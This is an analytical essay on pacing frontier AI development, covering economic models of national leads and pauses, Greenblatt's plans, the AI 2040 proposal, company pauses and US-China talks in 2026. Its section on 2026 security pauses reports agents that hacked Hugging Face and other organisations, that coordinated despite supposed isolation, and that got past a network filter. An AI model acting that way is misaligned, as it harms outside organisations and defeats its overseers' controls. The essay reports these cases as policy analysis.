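The economist Li Gan, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), models this period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed it lasts 18 months, but half of the progress comes in the last three months. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe over the whole period, with three-quarters of the danger in those last three months. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, and are not Gan's own forecasts.

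Delay has two opposite effects on risk in the model. It allows more safety research, and an extra year of that research at the normal rate cuts the danger at each later level of capability by almost two-thirds. But a slower developer also spends more months with dangerous AI systems in use. Delay is worthwhile only if the research reduces risk by more than the extra months add.

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets "pacing" as controlling when developers reach a given level of capability, in one country or worldwide.

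### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, orders his plans by how much political will they need. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and would provide about ten years for safety work. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years for this work. Plan C needs only one company, which uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D a small team inside a company works on safety with limited computing power while the company continues developing AI. Plan E has almost no dedicated safety effort.

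Only Plan B clearly spends a national lead. In Plan C, a company's lead is presumably over its closest competitor, which may well be American, so the company could use up its entire lead without reducing the country's. Under Plan B, the government would have to slow every leading American developer, since otherwise the second-placed company would take the lead.

Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. These are personal judgements, and they assume that researchers can mostly solve alignment if they have enough time. He nevertheless recommends working mainly on Plans C and D. In Plan C the company would soon hand further safety work to AI systems, perhaps in a "janky" way, before anyone could be sure they could be trusted.

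### AI 2040 and an enforced tie

Greenblatt and five co-authors wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 whose main proposal is also called Plan A. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) attributes the proposal to a belief that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

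Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but speaks only for himself, explains the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They then use sales records and the huge power demands of data centres to find the existing chips, and the AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5 per cent. Each country moves its chips to data centres that the other can audit with monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to prepare.

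Both countries continue development under a ceiling on capability, which they raise at the same rate. They pause development in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. Guards, restricted networks and constant monitoring are meant to contain these systems even if some have harmful aims. The systems then work on alignment, and development resumes around 2040.

Under Plan A, the United States would give up more than it would under a pause, because a pause at present levels would keep China behind, while a common ceiling would let it catch up. The AI Futures Project expects this to help persuade Beijing, which would get "an enforced tie" in a race it is losing. Bernard Baruch's 1946 proposal would have left the United States as the only country with atomic bombs until the last stage. Plan A avoids that asymmetry, but it may be much harder to win support for in Washington.

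The plan also limits how long the delay should last. Alexander points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A cheater might also use the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors missed, although the AI Futures Project calculates that the cheater would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage that way. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI will eventually need so little hardware that no inspector could find it.

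Critics disagree about which part of the plan is weakest. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want faster AI development, reject the premise that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Other critics want tighter limits. One, replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement, argues that researchers could discover a far more efficient algorithm while inspectors are watching data centres, and that governments should restrict who may learn about new methods. The plan tries to slow research on algorithms but also requires the ideas to be public.

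If the American and Chinese governments kept an efficient method secret between them, each could run it in a hidden facility, and neither could be sure that the other was not doing so. Publishing the method would let many more people use it. Neither approach is safe once a small cluster of computers is enough, which is a good reason to finish the safety work before then. The scenario also includes a longer pause, Plan S, which one author says might be better than Plan A.

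Another reader objected that the scenario depends on American leaders accepting by 2028 that AI companies are racing towards superintelligence and that China is central to the problem. A government that believed this might take over the companies, which the scenario does not consider.

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead first

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues for building a larger lead before anything else. It says the United States and its allies could lock in an advantage of 12 to 24 months if they act soon. To do so, they would close loopholes in the export controls on advanced chips, stop Chinese developers from "distilling" American models (training their own models on the American models' answers), and speed up the use of AI in democracies.

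The paper gives two reasons why a longer lead would help safety. Companies in a close race feel pressure to skip tests before release, and their governments hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also thinks a large American advantage would offer the best prospects for productive talks with China. Most of the paper, however, is about the danger that the Chinese Communist Party could use powerful AI for repression and military advantage. The paper does not commit the United States to slowing down once it has the longer lead. Four months later, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued for such a slowdown.

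Anthropic competes with the companies that these measures would hold back, so it has a commercial interest in them. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* challenges two of the paper's assumptions. Earlier predictions that human-level AI was two years away have proved wrong, and a new capability may take a long time to spread through an army or an economy. If either objection is right, a government could spend years building a lead for an emergency that comes later than it expects.

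A larger US lead should make a tie more attractive to China but give the United States less reason to offer one. Baruch had the same incentive to hold out when he thought delay favoured his side. The United States would also be asking China for trust while trying to restrict its access to chips.

### How far ahead the United States is

Published estimates mostly put the American lead at less than a year, but they measure different things.

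| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 6 or 7 months | The present gap, while Chinese developers can learn from American ones |
| ChinaTalk | 13 or 14 months | The gap if they could not |
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 8 months | A judgement of how long ago the leader was where the follower is now |
| Anthropic | At least several months | The capability of each country's best models |
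| Chan | Several months or more | Results on industry benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and long tasks |

Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate, which comes with a second judgement that China would need about 12 months to catch up if American developers stopped. The last estimate in the table comes from Kyle Chan's testimony to a House committee. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is a goal rather than an estimate, so it does not belong in the table.

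Two common comparisons are poor measures of the national lead. The first is between the best open model, which anyone can download, and the best closed one. Anthropic says that Chinese developers increasingly keep their best models closed, so this comparison can leave those models out. The second uses only tests of hacking ability, and a country can be well ahead in hacking without being equally far ahead in research or engineering.

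The gap in computing power, or "compute", is much larger than the gap in model performance. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Another study it cites estimates that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Compute affects how fast a country can advance, but it doesn't show how many months ahead the country is.

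How long a lead would last also depends on China's aims. Chan says that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not trying to build AI that matches the full range of human abilities. A country with those aims might not race to overtake a paused United States. But the pause could change China's aims by giving it a chance to take the lead.

### How a six-month lead could last a year

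In Gan's model the follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying gets harder as the gap closes, because less remains to copy. A leader that halts may therefore stay ahead for longer than its original lead. If own research closes a fixed amount $a$ each month and copying closes a fraction $\delta$ of the remaining gap, the follower erases an initial gap $G_0$ in

$$T=\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

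Suppose the follower has stayed six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. The formula then implies that about 80 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from copying. Each month it closes about 13 per cent of the remaining gap by copying and 3.4 per cent of the original gap through its own research. After six months, 31 per cent of the original gap is left. Closing that takes another six months, because the follower has less left to copy and must rely more on its own research.

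In Gan's full model, which adds growing computing power and AI that speeds up research, the share from copying is 81 per cent. Nobody has measured that share. Gan calculated it by taking the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and working out how much copying would make them consistent. The simple formula gives 94 per cent if the lead is four months instead of six, and 58 per cent if it is eight. The model therefore explains how a six-month lead could last for 12 months, but it is not independent evidence that the American lead would last that long.

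The result changes greatly if the follower does more of its own research. Without copying, Gan's assumptions give

$$T=12\log_2\left(1+\frac{1-2^{-L/12}}{\sqrt{c}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the lead in months and $c$ is the follower's compute as a fraction of the leader's. The square root reflects Gan's assumption that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research. Compute doubles every six months in both countries. The last three rows of this table apply the formula to Anthropic's figures.

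| Follower | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| 6 months behind, 81 per cent of progress from copying | 12.0 |
| 6 months behind, more own research, 61 per cent of progress from copying | 9.1 |
| 6 months behind, half the leader's compute, no copying | 6.0 |
| 6 months behind, equal compute, no copying | 4.4 |
| 6 months behind, one-eleventh of the leader's compute, no copying | 11.8 |
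| 12 months behind, one-eleventh of the leader's compute, no copying | 16.9 |
| 24 months behind, one-eleventh of the leader's compute, no copying | 21.6 |

A follower with equal compute needs less than six months because computers have improved since the leader did the same work. For the same reason, a 24-month lead would last less than 24 months in the final row.

The leader may have less than the 12 months in the first row, because Gan's follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. The follower in the second row does as much as about 7 per cent would allow, and it catches up in 9.1 months even though it copies at only about three-quarters of the first follower's rate. Even 7 per cent is below the one-eleventh (about 9 per cent) in Anthropic's source. If China's real share of compute is near one-eleventh, the United States would have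 to prevent almost all copying to get a full year from a six-month lead.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's model, it can cut the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 50 per cent to as little as 0.85 per cent and still keep its lead. At that minimum, it finishes after about 47 months instead of 18, just as the follower catches up. A six-month lead therefore allows a delay of 29 months. However, the delay is not worthwhile, because the follower spends much of that time developing dangerous systems of its own.

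### Whether a pause lowers the risk

Gan calculates the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world under two assumptions. The first is that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from its rival, for example by stopping the rival's programme. The second is that the slower country continues until it finishes too.

| What the countries do | First to finish ends the danger | Both countries finish |
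|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader limits capability research to 5% of compute and spends 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader slows whenever its own monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

Spending a lead alone looks very effective in the first column and nearly useless in the second. The difference depends on what the leader can do after finishing. If it can stop a dangerous foreign project, a year of its own safety work protects everyone. But other countries would have good reason to fear that power. Patell and Guest have shown how hard it would be for the leader to promise not to abuse it.

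The fourth row shows a danger of slowing down too late. The risk ceiling makes the leader safer when Gan considers the leader alone. With a rival racing, it raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent, because most of the delay comes near the end, when the follower can catch up with very capable systems. In Gan's main example, the best time for the leader to start a 12-month pause is at the beginning, when AI first automates machine learning engineering. If the whole period takes 36 months instead of 18, the best time is almost 15 months in. A government that did not know how fast AI was about to improve would not know when to start the pause.

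### The time left to answer a secret advance

A mutual pause can last longer than a unilateral one because the rival is not supposed to advance. But Gan argues that such an agreement becomes harder to keep the longer it lasts. Compute keeps growing while both countries hold their capabilities fixed, so a follower that cheats later can close the same gap faster. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two.

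To find out when cooperation would fail, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly without an answer gets 3.2, and the country it leaves behind gets 0.6. If monitors catch the cheater in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race. Cheating does not pay if the chance $p$ of catching it in time satisfies

$$1.0\,p+3.2\,(1-p)\le 2.5$$

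That requires $p$ to be at least 32 per cent. Each country would spend at most 1.5 on monitoring, because that is how much it gains by pausing instead of racing. At Gan's assumed price, 1.5 buys enough monitoring to detect an ongoing violation after 18 months on average. At that rate, the chance of detection reaches 32 per cent after 6.9 months. From month 18.9, the follower needs less than 6.9 months to catch up, so neither country would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating.

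The 18.9-month figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Modest changes to these inputs would change the figure substantially.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
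| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Leader would get 55% of control after a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| Both do the same safety research and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Follower has equal compute and does not copy | Never possible |

The 55 per cent row complicates Anthropic's argument for a longer lead. A longer lead gives the United States more time to respond to cheating. But if it also makes an American victory more likely, China gains less from returning to the race when caught and less from the pause itself, so it is more tempted to cheat. Gan does not calculate which effect would be larger.

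Several of Gan's simplifications favour an agreement. A 32 per cent chance of detection may deter cheating, but a country that cheats anyway would succeed about two times in three, which few governments would find reassuring. Gan counts the resources needed for monitoring but not the risk that inspectors learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Gan also fixes the window for the leader's cheating at 12 months. If that window shrinks as compute grows, and a year's progress at full speed would be decisive, the date moves forward to month 12.4.

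The example also assumes that a follower that overtakes the paused leader has won something decisive, which has the opposite effect. Yet in Gan's own simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36-month pause still finishes first, because it does research much faster once it restarts. The follower therefore has no reason to cheat if the goal is to finish first.

The threat to restart may also be hard to believe. When Gan uses the scenario's 80 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing, the leader at first prefers falling behind to resuming a race that would probably kill everyone, and monitoring cannot deter a cheater who knows this. After about six months of safety research, the race is safe enough for the threat to be credible, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. A government that justifies a pause by publicly stressing the danger of AI therefore weakens its own threat to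 end it.

AI 2040's Plan A needs a pause of about five years among countries that a common ceiling has made roughly equal. In Gan's model, an agreement between equals lasts 12.4 months if a one-year lead would be decisive, and just under 23 months if a cheater has to finish the whole process to win. Both are far short of five years, but the model assumes that a cheater can secretly use a full-sized programme whose compute keeps growing. Plan A is designed to prevent that by tracking almost every chip.

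Gan's assumptions can also show how much the tracking would help. A hidden 1.5 per cent of a country's compute would allow about 12 per cent of its normal research speed. If that hidden compute doubled every six months, the hidden project could make a year's worth of full-speed progress in just over three years from the start of the pause. If it stayed the same size, the project would need almost 12 years, close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade. Auditing new chips therefore matters more than finding the last few old ones. Better algorithms would help a hidden project much as extra chips would, so the longer estimate holds only if Plan A can also slow research on algorithms.

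## What the US government and AI companies have done with their lead, 2025–2026

The United States had adopted none of these plans by early December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, stopped parts of their work in the summer and autumn, mainly to repair their own security. In September several executives also said they wanted the industry to slow down, but no joint slowdown had followed by December. These security repairs and offers to competitors came from companies. The government has made no decision comparable to Nixon's on biological weapons, which gave up part of a national advantage.

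### The aim of dominance

On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, President Trump issued an order promising to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, which the House Science Committee (2026) cites in a hearing charter. In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which treats the US lead as something to keep and extend. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the plan calls winning the AI race a national security and economic imperative. In the plan, Trump wrote that American dominance should be "unquestioned and unchallenged".

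Another order followed on 2 June 2026. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), its goals were to promote innovation and reduce burdensome regulation. It also told the government to work with companies to protect computer systems from attack and American technology from theft, and it covered the review of frontier models. The companies welcomed the order, and Anthropic called it an important step in "strengthening America's leadership in AI" (Fortune, 2026).

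Anthropic was itself holding back at the time, but only in deployment. Only a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and large technology companies, had access to its Mythos model, and Anthropic added 150 organisations to the group on the day of the order. A company that limits access to one model can still develop the next at full speed.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages the risks of more capable models. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped that pledge in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published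 safety plans and risk reports.

The old pledge depended only on the danger and the state of the safeguards, while the new policy also depends on how close competitors are. The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead without making anyone safer. But if two companies with this policy are a month apart and both believe their next model is dangerous, neither has to pause, because neither has a significant lead. This is true even if each would prefer that both paused.

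The lead here belongs to a company, as in Greenblatt's Plan C, so Anthropic could have no lead even while the United States was well ahead of China.

### Pauses to repair security

The pauses of 2026 began with incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

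Both companies then stopped some of their work, much of it reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. The August dates below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported the September pause, and Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report about the shelved release.

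| Company | What it stopped | Reason or occasion | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Stronger controls after the attack | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | External hacking evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Alignment and security work after the breaches | Several weeks for the training |
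| OpenAI, by 25 September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Agents that evaded its controls | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Open-ended |

The reports disagree about what prompted the September pause, but both explanations concern OpenAI's control over its own systems. The Press Trust of India attributes the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

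These pauses probably reduced the United States' lead very little. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. Anthropic had released a new model two days before that. When one American company stops for a few weeks, the others can carry on, so the country's best model may arrive no later than it would have otherwise. The September pause was broader and had no fixed end, so it could have reduced the lead more.

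A company also has ordinary commercial reasons to make such repairs. The agents had attacked other businesses, and few customers want a model that ignores the limits of its task. OpenAI and Anthropic did accept real delays, which shows that a frontier developer can stop at short notice. The delays are weaker evidence that they would stop a model that worked as intended out of concern for what it might later make possible.

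### Offers to slow down together

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* that summer could not commit their employers to anything, but Amodei runs Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the evaluators.

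ANI, an Indian news agency, reported the first replies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that AI companies did not need to slow down together. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

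Altman and Amodei thus agreed to let inspectors in before anyone had agreed on a limit. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, embedded evaluators would raise the chance of detecting a violation, but companies do not yet have a rule to violate. Starting with inspection could still show companies whether outsiders can judge a model's capabilities without taking trade secrets to a competitor, and any later limit would depend on the answer.

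Zuckerberg's reluctance may matter more than Musk's approval. If companies will pause only while they have a significant lead, one strong competitor that refuses to slow down can keep the others from pausing.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes his warning that it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than they are. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path", but that is not a commitment to slow down. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development.

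### Trump's reply and the White House Accord

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within two days. Axios reported on 14 September that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Before his summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping on 24 September, he said of AI that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Bloomberg, as cited in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two days later he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press.

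On 29 September he nevertheless signed an agreement on AI safety with six executives: Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. It is one page long and has the title "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four things that each company has to do:

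- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them as well
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls and see that the company fixes any problems.

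None of these terms limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may develop it. An auditor who found a serious fault might delay a model while the company fixed the fault, but a company with good controls could comply with the accord and still develop models as fast as it can. The terms address the summer's incidents but not Amodei's question about pace.

The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the document names no common auditor or single testing method. The signatories did accept that it might "make sense" to turn the measures into law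 over time.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It is working on ways for the government to receive reports of hacking and other AI incidents, but it is not a regulator, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Neither federal law nor the accord requires companies to report such incidents.

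The government has little capacity to check the companies' work itself. Delo puts the annual budget of the government's main AI testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British equivalent, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

On 3 December, two months after the signing, the administration's task force met the signatories to set some deadlines for the checks that the accord had promised. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

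### Talks with China

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The officials met during trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called their exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers, and the two sides proposed a way to alert each other to dangerous incidents (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

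Trump claimed that China also wanted to leave AI where it was. At the White House the same day, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). After the summit, the White House announced on 25 September that the two countries had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and would create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the Chinese one does not use Trump's term and sets the next exchange for November, while the American one says "by November".

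Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Bessent had said nine days earlier that their meeting would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. By 4 December, news coverage showed no sign of a separate formal session of the dialogue or an agreement on testing. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites Reuters sources who said that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the incident channel was not working and officials were relying on direct contact with each other. Even a working channel would carry little information if companies did not have to report incidents to their own governments.

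The one new result concerned weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that both presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". Neither government put this in a written statement. In its account of the meeting, China said only that the countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account mentions no limits on military systems. The agreement Bessent described is broader but much vaguer than the one President Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which was that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

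This limits use and leaves both countries free to build whatever they like. It would also be very hard to verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. A drone looks the same from a satellite whether or not an officer approves each strike. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new command to expand the use of AI and drones, so the understanding has not led Washington to hold back from building such systems.

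Trump's language softened a little. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes him promising "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". At the same summit he said "we have to watch it". He and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

China's own restraint is uncertain. Delo reports that Beijing has sent officials into AI laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. The Chinese government has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones, but several agencies share oversight and some lack technical expertise. If those discussions produced a limit, American officials would still need a way to confirm it.

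### Staying ahead as a safety policy

In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the administration also tried to protect the American lead. On 15 November the State Department announced a declaration in which the United States and nine partner countries, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, promised to act together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. A Chinese spokeswoman objected to "closed, exclusive groupings". The next day the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres.

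China is still allowed to buy some American chips. The best one available under licence is Nvidia's H200, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that orders have been few. Such sales can shorten a lead, but they do not use it to improve safety, because the leader does not slow down.

Bessent gave the administration's reasoning on 20 November: "We must stay ahead." He said that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American companies to remain at the frontier. This argument is reasonable for foreign hackers, since better models can help defenders find weaknesses first. It does not apply to the incidents that led OpenAI and Anthropic to stop work in 2026, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American.

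## Whether the historical cases are evidence about AI

The argument from these cases to AI has three premises: that leading states have held back from dangerous technologies before, that AI resembles those technologies in the ways that mattered, and that the reasons that persuaded earlier leaders to hold back would also persuade an American government. People who agree about the history can still disagree about AI, because the second and third premises don't follow from the first.

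The amount of evidence needed depends on the conclusion. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that no leading state ever gives up an advantage. Arguing that restraint in AI is likely requires knowing how often leading states held back when they could have gone ahead, which takes a representative sample of cases.

Some scholars think the comparison is useful even if it predicts nothing. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI has uses across the economy. Hatz replies that nuclear history still supplies concepts such as deterrence, warns against approaches that failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study the history, but borrowing a concept such as deterrence doesn't show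 how likely a government is to hold back.

### The hopeful reading

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. He subjectively rates how strong each restraint was and how well it carries over to advanced AI. In his Verfassungsblog essay, he argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because an unbuilt weapon leaves few traces and, when a state drops a promising project, later writers tend to assume it would never have worked.

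Maas's examples include plans for nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several space-based missile defences, which the United States dropped partly because of risk and treaty commitments. Edward Teller's design for a 10-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima, was never built. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. Maas concludes that states have held back more often than one would expect from their rational interests.

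The examples vary widely, though. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for 5,000 years because nobody had thought of it, and English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Neither group was giving up a lead. Most of the countries that abandoned nuclear weapons programmes were not leaders either, and several could rely on an ally's weapons. Maas says that many of his cases need much more analysis. Far fewer than 160 will remain if we count only those in which a leader gave up something it could have built and expected to matter.

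Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when people face a technology that threatens their existence. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report would have seemed absurd a few years before 1946, yet it became the basis of American policy. A plan to slow AI could therefore still win support later, even though the US government would reject it today.

But they also warn that such support can be "tenuous and cynical", and they expect policymaking to look more like "muddling through" than grand strategy. They think politically skilled technical experts may be very influential, and that public opinion may favour cooperation but is easy to manipulate. Secrecy may do harm, as it did when Groves's claims about uranium went unchallenged. The United States also kept building bombs while it negotiated. The Baruch Plan is therefore better evidence that a leader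 may offer to give up its advantage than that it will do so.

### The sceptical reading

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that major powers have never clearly agreed to hold back a powerful weapon unless they could easily replace it. On this view, leaders gave up weapons that were marginal or replaceable and kept those that seemed decisive. The main American cases fit this description well.

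| Technology | What the United States gave up | What could do much of the same job |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1946 | Nothing, though it offered to | Nothing |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Nothing | Large fission bombs |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Its stock and offensive programme | Nuclear weapons |
| Multiple warheads, 1970 | Nothing | Its existing missiles |
| Missile defence, 1972 | A nationwide defence | Offensive missiles, for deterrence |
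| Anti-satellite missiles, 2022 | Destructive tests | Missile defence interceptors |

The United States had a substitute each time it held back, but it also had substitutes for the hydrogen bomb and multiple warheads and went ahead with both anyway. A substitute seems to make restraint possible without making it likely, which gives less reason to expect restraint than the sceptics' claim does.

One reply is that the sceptical claim is too easy to defend, because once a state has given up a weapon, almost anyone can find a reason why it was marginal. In *No True Scotland*, an essay about premodern societies, Maas warns against choosing historical evidence in a way that makes a theory impossible to disprove. He prefers to admit a wide range of cases and then weigh each one. For weapons, this means judging a technology's importance by what officials thought before the decision. Biological weapons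 still look marginal by that standard, since every agency except the Joint Chiefs was willing to give up the offensive programme. Missile defence is harder to dismiss as marginal, because half the Senate wanted to go ahead with it in 1969 and Soviet leaders feared it would work.

### How people choose the cases

The usual list of precedents is short and almost entirely American, and most people who compile such lists set out to find cases of restraint. AI Impacts' *resisted technological temptations project* describes a typical method, in which researchers look for possible cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, then pick a promising one to study. This is a sensible way to find examples, but it can't show how common restraint is, because nobody has made a matching list of cases where states gave in to temptation.

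Even if all 160 of Maas's candidates were genuine, the share of temptations that states resisted would depend on how many they faced. It would be half if they had faced 320, but 1 per cent if they had faced 16,000. Maas also points out that records are missing, so the true number resisted may be well above 160, which would raise the share. Nobody knows how many temptations states faced or how many cases of restraint are missing from the records.

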